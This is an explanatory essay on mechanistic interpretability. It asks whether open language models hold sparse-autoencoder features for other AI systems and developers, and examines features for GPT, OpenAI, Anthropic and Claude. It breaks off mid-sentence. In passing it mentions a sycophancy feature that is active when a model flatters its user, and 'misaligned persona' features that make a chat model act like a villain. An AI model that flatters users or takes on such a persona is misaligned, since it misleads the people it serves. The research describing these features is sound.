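# Whether language models internally represent other AI systems and their developers

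## What counts as representing another AI system

Language models learn from text, including many recent news reports, forum threads and software documents that mention ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or their developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model trained on such text can usually answer questions about these products. It is less clear whether the model represents them internally, meaning that some pattern of activity inside it appears when the text concerns ChatGPT, for example, and affects what the model writes next. Outside researchers can look for such patterns in open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters.

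A model's answers can't show whether it represents another AI system, because quite different internal processes can produce the same answer. Mechanistic interpretability studies those processes, and among its main tools are dictionary methods, which split a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of recurring components called features. Researchers then check which texts make each feature active. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) counts it as a major strength of these methods that nobody has to specify beforehand what to look for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard probes (classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept) as more direct once a researcher knows which concept matters. "ChatGPT" is easy enough to specify, but a probe detects only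 the distinction its designer chose. A model might have one component for all chatbots, one for each product, one for each company, or none of these, and a dictionary method might show which.

The sentence "The assistant made by Sam Altman's company refused" names neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT, but a reader who knows that Altman runs OpenAI will think of ChatGPT. The sentence is a useful test of what a model represents, because a mechanism that only detects those names would not respond to it.

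### Where the information would sit

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another; a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, and this running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, simplified a little, the stream h after layer l is

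h_l = h_(l−1) + Attention_l + MLP_l

so that at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. In the two small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied, the vector has 512 and 1,024 numbers.

In the test sentence, the word "company" starts with the same vector it would have in a sentence about a bakery. Attention can then bring in information from "Sam Altman", and a later MLP block can add what the model learned in training about the company he runs. If both steps happen, the stream above "company" carries information about OpenAI, and attention can then copy it to the stream above "refused".

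To recognise that information, a researcher needs some idea of the form it takes. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors. Moving a vector along that direction strengthens the concept, and the vector's projection onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea is older than today's models. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, recalls that in early word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". A strong version of the hypothesis holds that all concepts work this way, and a weak version holds that some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. A model may therefore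 have a direction for OpenAI or ChatGPT that captures only part of what it stores about them.

A concept usually does not have one number, or neuron, to itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The common explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. This too is a hypothesis, and neurons can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

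### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions. Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token. The SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x' = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and sets every negative result to zero (the function ReLU). The outcome, f, is a list much longer than x, and each entry gives the strength of one feature. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum: each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and f supplies the weights. Training adjusts all the weights, over a very large number of tokens, to make this loss small:

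L = ‖x − x'‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n)

The squared error penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second term penalizes feature activity, with weight λ. Without the second term, the network could copy its input and learn no useful units. The columns of W_d also need a fixed length (or the penalty has to account for their length). Otherwise the SAE could shrink f and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making f sparser. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled them to 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

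A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers per token and the model stores three concepts in it, along directions 120 degrees apart: AI assistants at (1, 0), OpenAI at (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking at (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder multiplies x by these same three directions, an arrangement Cunningham and colleagues also used, and the offsets are zero. At the token "assistant" only the first concept is present, with strength 2, so x = (2, 0). The three products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so f is (2, 0, 0). The SAE identifies the right concept even though the model stores three concepts in two numbers, and the reconstruction is exact. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2.

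At "company" the model adds OpenAI with strength 1, while AI assistants stay at 2. This gives x = (1.5, 0.87), with products 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the SAE outputs (1.5, 0, 0). It misses OpenAI because the overlap between the first two directions happens to cancel it. The squared error rises to 0.75 and the loss to 0.90. A more thorough search would have found the correct answer, (2, 1, 0), at a loss of only 0.3. Bricken and colleagues still preferred the weaker encoder, partly because they were concerned that a stronger method might recover information that the model itself cannot read. In a real model the directions lie in hundreds or thousands of dimensions and interfere much less, and training makes the encoder less crude than this one. Even so, an inactive feature is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

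In practice, SAE dictionaries also leave some of the variance in a model's activations unexplained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

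The loss used to train an SAE doesn't measure whether its features are meaningful. Grindrod's analogy is to print each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be interchangeable, so one could rebuild the whole vocabulary from a smaller set of strips, but the strips would reveal nothing about what any word means. SAE features often look interpretable, which is better evidence that they carry meaning than the reconstruction is, but the interpretation is added afterwards, usually as a label written by another language model. Grindrod also drew 25 features at random from five layers of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Their labels include roofing materials, sports injuries and video compression standards. None is about AI, which is unsurprising in so small a sample, but one is "references to specific tech products and their features". Text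 about ChatGPT could well activate a feature like that even if the model had nothing more specific for ChatGPT.

### Detecting a name and representing a thing

Three claims about such features are easy to confuse. The weakest is name detection, meaning that some feature responds to words such as "ChatGPT". A stronger claim is entity representation, meaning that the model holds connected information about the product or company, whichever words refer to it. The strongest is that the model has an internal stance, positive or negative, towards the entity that alters the model's behaviour.

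Some features only detect a piece of text. Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active almost only on apostrophes, and only in some contexts; other features cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Removing it lowered the model's score for a following "s" more than for any other token. Even a simple text detector can therefore affect the output, so a causal effect alone doesn't show that a "ChatGPT" feature does more than detect the name. A feature is enough to establish the weak claim if it is active where the name occurs and inactive in ordinary text without it. A feature that only detects "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" would have zero activation on the test sentence.

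Suppose instead that a candidate OpenAI feature does become active at "company". This is some evidence that the feature represents OpenAI, but it may be responding to the string "Sam Altman", which often appears near "OpenAI". Two altered sentences would help distinguish these possibilities. "The dog trained by Sam Altman's neighbour refused" keeps Altman's name but doesn't refer to OpenAI. "The assistant made by Dario Amodei's company refused" keeps the original structure but refers to Anthropic. A feature for OpenAI should be inactive, or nearly so, on both.

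A model can activate a feature for something its prompt doesn't name. Grindrod describes experiments in which researchers at Anthropic traced how a model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Features for capitals and for states became active, then a feature for Texas, which raised the probability of "Austin". Getting from Altman to OpenAI requires the same kind of intermediate step. Features can also respond to more than English words. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions in several languages and to photographs, although they had trained the SAE on text alone. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate it as well, so it is not entirely specific to the Golden Gate Bridge.

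Connected knowledge is harder to show than recognition. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a middle layer of GPT-J, an open model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit had some of the expected consequences, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but a prompt beginning "Rome has a tower called" failed to bring up the Eiffel Tower. The method also seemed more sensitive to words than to concepts, and it handled "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately. To count as connected knowledge, an entity representation of OpenAI should link the company to its product and the product back to the company, and it should hold across different wordings and languages. A feature that responds to a long list of OpenAI-related phrases meets only part of this standard.

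### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes, a distinction that bears on all claims about stance. A concept, such as *humans* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, picks out a thing or a category. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false. An attitude is the way a system holds a proposition, whether as a model of how things are, as a goal, with some probability, or as a supposition for the sake of argument. The same concepts can appear in different propositions. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

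The test sentence has the same problem in a milder form. A dictionary might show three active features at the end of the sentence: OpenAI, AI assistants and refusing. The same three could be active after "Sam Altman's company refused the assistant", where the roles are reversed. A list of active features leaves out who did what to whom. Chalmers sees a possible remedy in work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one set of probes to find names and countries in a model's activations and another to determine which belonged together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". SAEs do not identify these pairings. Even the full proposition would not be enough, because a model could represent the refusal by OpenAI's assistant as a fact about the world, as a premise in someone's short story, or as an example for its own next reply.

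Some features are not concepts. Templeton and colleagues report a feature for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so this feature may mark a disposition of the model. Researchers might likewise label a feature "ChatGPT" because it is active whenever a model writes in the manner of ChatGPT, with the familiar apologies and disclaimers, even though the feature marks only a style. Chalmers allows that other features may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes such as uncertainty, though he finds it far from obvious that SAEs capture goals or probabilities.

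Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use it both for a component inside the model and for the thing in the world that the component is supposed to represent. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Showing that a model has an "OpenAI feature" therefore takes two steps, finding a direction in the model's activations and showing that its content is the company. Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence that most theories of content rely on. One is information, meaning that the state reliably occurs when the thing in question is present. The other is use, meaning that the state drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Lists of texts that activate a feature provide evidence of information. Evidence of use comes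 from interventions such as steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations and observe how the output changes.

Neither kind of representation amounts to a stance. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively and identified itself as the bridge, but this doesn't show that the model was fond of it. Similarly, if amplifying an OpenAI feature makes a model constantly bring up OpenAI, the result shows what the feature is about, but not whether the model is for or against the company. Evidence of a stance would be a shift in the model's judgments for or against OpenAI. For instance, the model might grade the same answer lower when the prompt attributes it to OpenAI, and stop doing so when researchers suppress the feature.

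A model does not need a mind to represent another AI system or hold a stance toward it. Chalmers proposes a broader category of generalised attitudes, under which even a thermostat has a goal. In that sense, whether an internal state counts as a stance depends on what the state does. Williams and colleagues describe a similar condition that philosophers have set for belief, under which a state that carries information counts only if the system uses it in a way that fits its content. They add that a state can satisfy such conditions to varying degrees, which seems right for stances too. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the mere existence of a feature, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

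### AI in general, a named system, its developer

The test sentence is also ambiguous in a way that no theory of attitudes will resolve. "Assistant" refers to a kind of thing, "the assistant made by Sam Altman's company" refers to a product, and "Sam Altman's company" refers to a firm with staff, investors and a reputation. People switch between these meanings in everyday writing. For example, the headline "OpenAI refused" could refer to a chatbot's reply or a decision by the board. The names are ambiguous too, since Gemini is also a constellation and Claude is a common first name.

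If a feature is active on text about both a company and its models, a label such as "OpenAI and its models" may be accurate, but then no finding about the feature can count as a finding about the models in particular. If researchers amplify the feature and hostile text appears, that text might echo newspaper coverage of the company's conduct, which has little to do with how one AI system treats another.

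The features in an SAE's dictionary may not match the model's own categories, for two reasons. The first is feature splitting, which Barez and colleagues describe, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for the word "bank", for example, might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. A single feature covering ChatGPT and OpenAI may therefore reflect a dictionary that was too small to separate them. The second is feature absorption, where a general feature stops activating on some of its own cases because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "short". A general feature for AI assistants could likewise fail to activate on "ChatGPT", and someone who looked only at that feature would wrongly conclude that the model does not class ChatGPT with other assistants.

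Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide up a network, and suggest judging each division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. By that standard, a researcher studying how a model treats rival products needs a dictionary fine enough to distinguish a product from its company, while a coarser one may be enough to test whether the model represents AI as a topic.

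Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary must be to give it a feature of its own. Their largest dictionary held 34 million features, yet only a little over half of London's boroughs had one. ChatGPT presumably appears often enough in most training text to get a feature, but a lesser-known system, or a developer that rarely makes the news, may have none in any published dictionary even if the model can describe it accurately. Chance also affects which concepts get features. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, and the rare features vary most.

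## How features for AI systems are found in open models

Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model is expensive, so someone who wants to know whether a model has a ChatGPT feature will usually start with a dictionary that others have published. The main place to browse these dictionaries is Neuronpedia, a public website that has a page for each feature and lets visitors search 50 million features and similar vectors from many models.

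The researcher first chooses a model and a dictionary, then looks for candidate features by searching feature labels or by running prompts about AI systems and ranking the features that become active. The researcher then reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and the output words that the candidate makes more likely.

### The public dictionaries

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides the widest coverage, with dictionaries for every layer of every model in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes separate tools for the versions that Google tuned for chat. The developers used Matryoshka training, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires the small ones to reconstruct the activations on their own. This should make narrow features less likely to absorb broader ones.

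Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published dictionaries for two of Meta's Llama models. According to its January 2025 post *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, one dictionary covers only layer 50 of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the other covers only layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter model. On average, 121 features are active at a time in the larger model's dictionary and 91 in the smaller model's. A concept that a Llama model represents clearly only at some other layer may have no feature in its dictionary.

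The interpretability researcher Andy Arditi has trained dictionaries for several more models. A Neuronpedia newsletter lists his SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, at seven layers of each. He and a colleague named Chen used them to look for "misaligned persona" features, which make a chat model behave like a villain. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page hosts his dictionaries for that open-weight OpenAI model. Researchers have also tested a feature for OpenAI in the same model by steering.

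The choice of layer matters because layers near the input tend to process spelling, while those near the output tend to predict the next word. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. Most people who search for features have less choice and use layers on which someone has already trained a sparse autoencoder.

### How language models write the labels

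A dictionary can hold hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this practice in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations improved them, but they remained worse than human-written ones.

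Neuronpedia still uses an adapted version of that method, listed on the site as *oai_token-act-pair*. The labelling model receives texts as lists of tokens, each paired with the feature's activation at that token, and describes what the active tokens have in common. This produces fairly long labels. Many of the short labels come from a newer method, *np_acts-logits-general*, in which the labelling model receives 24 tokens around the point of strongest activation in each text, the token at that point, and the ten output words that the feature promotes most. Another method, *np_max-act-logits*, supplies the same information and is an attempt to replicate the labelling that Anthropic used in its own research.

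The writer of a short label has seen the words the feature promotes, so it is not surprising when the label matches them. A feature that is labeled "Anthropic" and promotes pieces of the word "Anthropic" provides closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Labels also depend on which model writes them. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one feature in gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 mini's label is about numeric percentages, especially in finance, while GPT-5's is about fixed-rate securities and the calculation of their yields. A search for "face value" would probably find the feature under GPT-5's label, which includes that term, but could easily miss it under GPT-5 mini's.

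Some recent labels on Neuronpedia are unusable, such as "M", "study what", a list of words beginning with "Shak", and one that runs to hundreds of words because the labelling model printed its own reasoning where the label should be. Neuronpedia's label for a feature in Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary has the same defect. Other features have no label, such as one in Gemma 3 12B that Neuronpedia listed with "No Explanations Found". In early 2026, Neuronpedia was still labelling Gemma Scope 2 features for some models. A label search for "DeepSeek" that returns nothing is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has no DeepSeek feature.

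### Searching with prompts

Running a prompt through the model avoids the problem of missing labels. Neuronpedia returns the most active features for any text a visitor enters, either over the whole text or token by token, for Llama 3.3 70B and several other models.

Templeton and colleagues used a version of this method to check which concepts had features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active at its last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a human judged whether the description singled out the concept. A feature described as "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a Feynman feature, while one described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely pass.

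A single prompt about ChatGPT will activate many features unrelated to ChatGPT, so it helps to compare several prompts. Suppose a researcher records the peak activations of three features on "ChatGPT refused", "The assistant made by Sam Altman's company refused" and "The baker refused". The features might have similar scores on the first prompt but differ on the other two. With invented numbers, the first feature might score 9, 0 and 0, as a detector for the name would. The second might score 8, 5 and 0, making it a better candidate for a feature that represents the system or its developer. The third might score 7, 7 and 7, in which case it may respond to refusal or to the sentence structure.

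The most active features aren't always those that matter most for the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues show this with the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', which Sonnet should complete with "sad" and not "happy". Several of the most active features responded only to the start of the text. Leaving those aside, the top feature was for a wish to be alone, but the next two detected "be" in phrases like "want to be" and the word "alone". A feature for sadness, which was among the two most important for the answer, came to the top only when the researchers ranked features by attribution:

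a_j = f_j (g · d_j)

Here f_j is the activation of feature j and d_j is its direction. The gradient g gives the rate at which the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" changes as the residual stream moves in each direction. A feature scores highly if it is active and its direction favours "sad". Attribution is an approximation, but in the paper's case studies its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of setting each feature to zero. To find a feature that links Altman to his product, one could use the prompt "The assistant made by Sam Altman's company is called" and rank features by how much they favour "ChatGPT" over "Claude".

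### What the promoted words are

At the end of the model, a matrix U turns the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The higher the score, the likelier the model is to write that token next. The residual stream is a running total, so a feature's direction d also contributes to these scores directly, and the contribution is easy to compute without running the model at all:

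s = U d

Neuronpedia lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values of s. In the toy residual stream with two numbers, OpenAI had the direction (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose the row of U for the token "GPT" is (0.2, 1.0). For each unit of its strength, the feature adds −0.1 + 0.87 = 0.77 to the score of "GPT". If the row for "recipe" is (−0.5, −0.9), the feature adds 0.25 − 0.78 = −0.53 to its score, which makes "recipe" less likely.

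The calculation leaves out what later layers do with the feature. It leaves out more for features in earlier layers, and even a clear list of words can mislead. Anthropic's interpretability team describes one such feature in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes its work. The feature's top words were almost all versions of "green", but the later features it fed into dealt mostly with colour codes such as #6dbe5b. A second "green" feature was connected to the names of colours in several languages and to a feature for saying "green". Someone who read only the promoted words might have taken the two features for duplicates.

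The size of a score depends on the model and on how the SAE scales its directions, so a score of 1.1 in one model can't be compared with 0.15 in another. It is fairer to compare the most promoted and most suppressed words on a single page. If their scores are about equal in size and neither list has a theme, the lists are probably noise.

### A feature for language models in Gemma 3 27B

Layer 40 of 62 in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B has a feature that Neuronpedia lists as number 9668 in a dictionary of about 262,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave it the short label "GPT, ChatGPT, OpenAI LLMs". At a visitor's request, GPT-5 mini wrote a longer, broader label that describes mentions of specific large language models, such as Vicuna, GPT-4, LLaMA and Gemma, together with related technical discussion.

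The promoted words closely match the short label. The highest-scoring are "GPT" (1.12), "ChatGPT" (1.03) and "OpenAI" (0.95), followed by other spellings of the same names, the fragment "LL" (presumably the start of "LLM" or "LLaMA") and the word "model" in Chinese and English. The suppressed words are a jumble that includes "Xamarin", "chromosome" and "Motorcycles", and the strongest reaches only 0.40, so the list of promoted words is almost certainly not due to chance.

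The short label may be little more than a summary of that list, which Gemini was given. GPT-5 mini received only the activating texts, so its label is the better guide to what makes the feature active. The evidence suggests that the feature responds to the names of many language models and pushes the output mostly towards OpenAI's. This would make sense if people who discuss chatbots mention GPT more than any other model, because "GPT" would then be a good guess for the next name, whichever model was mentioned last.

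This feature would qualify as a ChatGPT feature under its short label but not its long one, by the standard that Templeton and colleagues applied to Feynman.

The feature's activation density is 0.527%, or about one token in 190. Neuronpedia computed this from 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, so the feature is active on about 2.7 tokens per prompt and about 640,000 in all. The rate probably varies a lot between conversations, since many never mention a language model and a few discuss little else. One token in 190 is still a high rate for a feature that responds only to names. The "related technical discussion" in the long label would help explain it.

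The long label names Gemma, which Google first released in 2024, but the prompts come from two collections of chatbot conversations published in 2023, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OASST1. Vicuna, GPT-4 and LLaMA, which the label also names, were already out by then. Either the sample includes newer replies, perhaps by Gemma itself, or GPT-5 mini added the name itself. If the replies are Gemma's, part of the feature's activity may come from passages in which the model introduces itself.

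The feature probably detects a class of names rather than "ChatGPT" in particular, and name detection is the weakest of the claims about such features. Nothing on the page distinguishes ChatGPT from OpenAI, or either of them from Vicuna. The labels and promoted words also don't show whether the feature would activate on the test sentence about Sam Altman's company, or whether it would activate less if the sentence were about Dario Amodei's company instead. The page doesn't show stance either, since a model could promote the word "ChatGPT" while praising the product or complaining about it.

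### A feature for OpenAI, or for affiliation, in Llama 3.1 8B

The second example is much less clear. It is feature 55902 in Arditi's dictionary for layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, roughly a third of the way through the model. Its short label on Neuronpedia, generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash, is "Associations/affiliations". The long label, generated by o4-mini, is about OpenAI, ChatGPT and "any party affiliated with them" in policy text.

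A search for "OpenAI" would have been unlikely to find this feature by its short label. A visitor to the site requested the long one. Other features in the dictionary may be just as closely related to AI developers but have only a vague label.

The two labels suggest different explanations. The feature may respond to OpenAI and its products, or it may respond to the legal language of affiliation, and OpenAI happened to be the company in the texts that activated it most. The second explanation would account for both labels. The long label also hints at it by quoting an entire phrase, which would be natural if the top texts were copies of the same passage. Testing the feature on "Toyota and any party affiliated with it" would help to decide, because the feature should activate there if it represents affiliation but not if it represents OpenAI.

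The promoted words don't help interpret the feature. They include "LOCK", "Prediction", "Financial" and the Russian word for "story", and none scores above 0.06. The strongest suppressed words reach 0.07. One suppressed fragment is "associ", which is the opposite of what a feature about associations should suppress and suggests that scores this small are not meaningful. The calculation also ignores effects that pass through later layers, which may be most of the feature's effect because layer 11 is early in the model. The feature may still play a role in the model, but this list is not evidence that it does.

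The feature has a density of 0.002%, so it is active on about one token in 50,000. A feature that responded to every mention of OpenAI or ChatGPT in chat logs would probably be active more often. The low density better fits a feature that responds to a narrow passage, but Neuronpedia lists the source of the texts only as "various", so it is hard to know how many mentions they contain.

The page lists the Pile as the SAE's dataset. The Pile is a collection of general text from 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, so any text containing "ChatGPT" must have come from somewhere else. According to Neuronpedia, the pages for this dictionary draw examples from chat as well as other text, so the "policy text" in the label may be something users pasted into a chatbot rather than a document OpenAI published.

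This page is therefore weak evidence even for name detection. It shows that at least one text about OpenAI activated the feature strongly enough for o4-mini to describe the feature in those terms.

### Anthropic, Claude and some near misses

Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B has a feature whose only label on Neuronpedia is "Anthropic". The tokens it promotes most strongly are "ropic" and "Anth", the two pieces of the company's name, but it promotes "rop" and "ony" almost as strongly. After "Anth", "rop" would continue "anthropology" and "ony" would complete "Anthony". This suggests the feature is at least partly about spelling. It may respond to "Anth" by promoting several ways to finish the word. The list also includes "Duke", which neither the company's name nor spelling explains.

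The sample behind this page is small. Neuronpedia ran 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each from LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 1.28 million tokens, and the feature was active on 0.015% of those tokens, or about 190. If "Anthropic" takes two tokens, that could be fewer than a hundred mentions. Testing the feature on sentences about the company, the anthropic principle in cosmology and someone called Anthony would show which of them it responds to.

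The name "Claude" is similarly ambiguous, since people had it long before a chatbot did. Neuronpedia describes one feature as occurrences and variations of the name "Claude". This label doesn't mention AI, and the feature's promoted words ("Cyc", "berger", "obuf") don't clarify which meaning applies. Neuronpedia also lists a feature at layer 3 of GPT-2 that promotes "Cla" and "Claude". That feature can only concern the name, or words that begin the same way, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded. A "Claude" feature in a recent model could be of the same kind, and a label such as "the name Claude" gives no reason to prefer the AI interpretation.

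Other features relate to AI without identifying a particular system or developer. The dictionary with the "Anthropic" feature also has one that Neuronpedia labels "language models", which promotes "BERT" (an older language model from Google), "Chat", "prompt" and "models". Another, labeled "fictional AI assistant", promotes "AI", "artificial" and "entity", though a second label on its Neuronpedia page mentions role-play instructions and the markers that separate turns in a chat. If the labels are right, this dictionary has separate features for a developer, the technology and a character that the technology plays. That is a finer division than in the Gemma feature, which mixes GPT, ChatGPT and OpenAI.

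Neuronpedia lists a feature for "technical models or designations" in the chat version of Google's small Gemma 2B. The feature promotes the word "model", singular or plural, in every capitalization. It might well activate on a sentence about an AI model, but nothing suggests that it distinguishes AI models from car models. The corresponding broad feature for developers is in Gemma 2 9B, and three Neuronpedia labels describe it as being about company names.

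| Model and layer | What the label describes | Top promoted tokens | Strongest promoted / suppressed score | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, 40 | Language models, or OpenAI's in particular | GPT, ChatGPT, OpenAI | 1.12 / 0.40 | 0.527% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 11 | Affiliation, or OpenAI and its affiliates | no theme | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.002% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 50 | Anthropic | ropic, Anth, anth | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.015% |
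| Llama 3.3 70B, 50 | Language models | BERT, Chat, gener | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.137% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 50 | Fictional AI assistant | AI, artificial, entity | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.294% |
| Gemma 2B, 12 | Technical models or designations | model, Model, MODEL | 1.42 / 0.58 | 0.066% |

The densities come from different samples of text, so only large differences between them mean much.

One search for a Gemini feature and one for a DeepSeek feature found no page. Many features have poor labels or none, so this is weak evidence that such features don't exist. The pages described here are examples, not a survey, so they show that some dictionaries contain features of this kind, but not how common they are or which companies' products are more likely to have one.

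### How the text determines what a search can find

Three bodies of text influence the result of a search. The model's training text limits what the model can represent. The text that researchers run through the model to train the SAE determines which directions the SAE learns as features. Neuronpedia then runs a third sample through the finished SAE to measure each feature's density and find the texts that activate it, so this sample also affects the labels.

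A dictionary can miss a concept that the model represents if the text used to train the dictionary doesn't mention it. Google released Gemma 2B in 2024, when any large collection of web text mentioned ChatGPT often. But according to Neuronpedia, Joseph Bloom trained the dictionary with the "model" feature on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages from 2019 that doesn't mention ChatGPT. A search of that dictionary for a ChatGPT feature would probably fail, mainly because of the choice of text rather than anything inside Gemma.

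Chat logs have the opposite effect. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between the public and chatbots, and model names are far more frequent in it than in ordinary web text because people often ask chatbots which model they are, who made them and how they compare with ChatGPT. Goodfire trained its dictionary for Llama 3 8B on these logs and built its later dictionaries on that work. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, mapped 16,384 features from the first Gemma Scope, which was made for Gemma 2, and found a similar pattern with programming. Many of the features concerned code, and the group thought this likely reflected the training data.

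Chat logs from 2023 are also out of date. Google launched Gemini in December of that year, and DeepSeek became widely known only in 2025. A dictionary that depends on such logs is more likely to have a feature for Vicuna, a model few people use today, than for Gemini or DeepSeek. This may partly explain why the GPT feature in Gemma 3 was easy to find and a Gemini feature was not.

The best measurements of how a concept's frequency affects whether it has a feature come from Templeton and colleagues. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while rare ones did not. The frequency a concept needed to have a feature was about the same in all four categories.

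That threshold depends on how many features are alive, meaning that they were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of the features in the researchers' smallest dictionary, of one million, were dead. In the largest the share was 65%, which left only about 12 million of its 34 million features alive. A concept had an even chance of its own feature at a frequency slightly below

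p = 1 / (number of living features)

For the largest dictionary, a concept must appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to be likely to have a feature. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with something like a billion live features.

If the same rule held for the dictionary of 262,000 features in Gemma 3, a name would need to occur about once in 262,000 tokens. "ChatGPT" surely occurs more often than that in chat logs. A developer mentioned once in a million tokens would fall well short of that rate, though it would have about an even chance of a feature in a dictionary of a million. However, the rule comes from a single model and may not apply to dictionaries trained differently, such as Gemma Scope 2's. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the frequency that mattered was in the SAE's training text or the model's, because the two were very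 similar.

A larger dictionary can make the search harder by splitting a concept into several features. One San Francisco feature in the smallest of the three dictionaries corresponded to two in the next and to eleven narrower ones in the largest. A dictionary of that size might have separate features for OpenAI's products, its lawsuits and its chief executive, and a researcher who tested only one of them would miss part of what the model represents about the company.

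A model can also represent a concept without a feature dedicated to it. Sonnet could name even the London boroughs that had no feature in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. A model might similarly represent DeepSeek by activating features for language models, companies and China together, in which case a search for a single DeepSeek feature would find nothing.

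## How to test whether a feature means what its label says

A label such as "OpenAI" is a language model's guess about a feature, based on a small sample of texts. The usual check is the detection score, which comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A second language model, the judge, reads the label and a shuffled set of texts, then predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. The score is the share of correct predictions. The test takes little compute because the judge doesn't have to find the word that activates the feature, but this also means an imprecise label can still score well.

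### The detection score and its weakness

In a simple version, the judge sees the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and ten random texts. A judge who guessed would score about 0.5, and a researcher might count a feature as interpretable if the judge scores at least 0.8, or 16 correct answers out of 20.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, uses 14 texts instead. Ten are random, two are among the most active, and the last two come from a sample that favours higher activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula:

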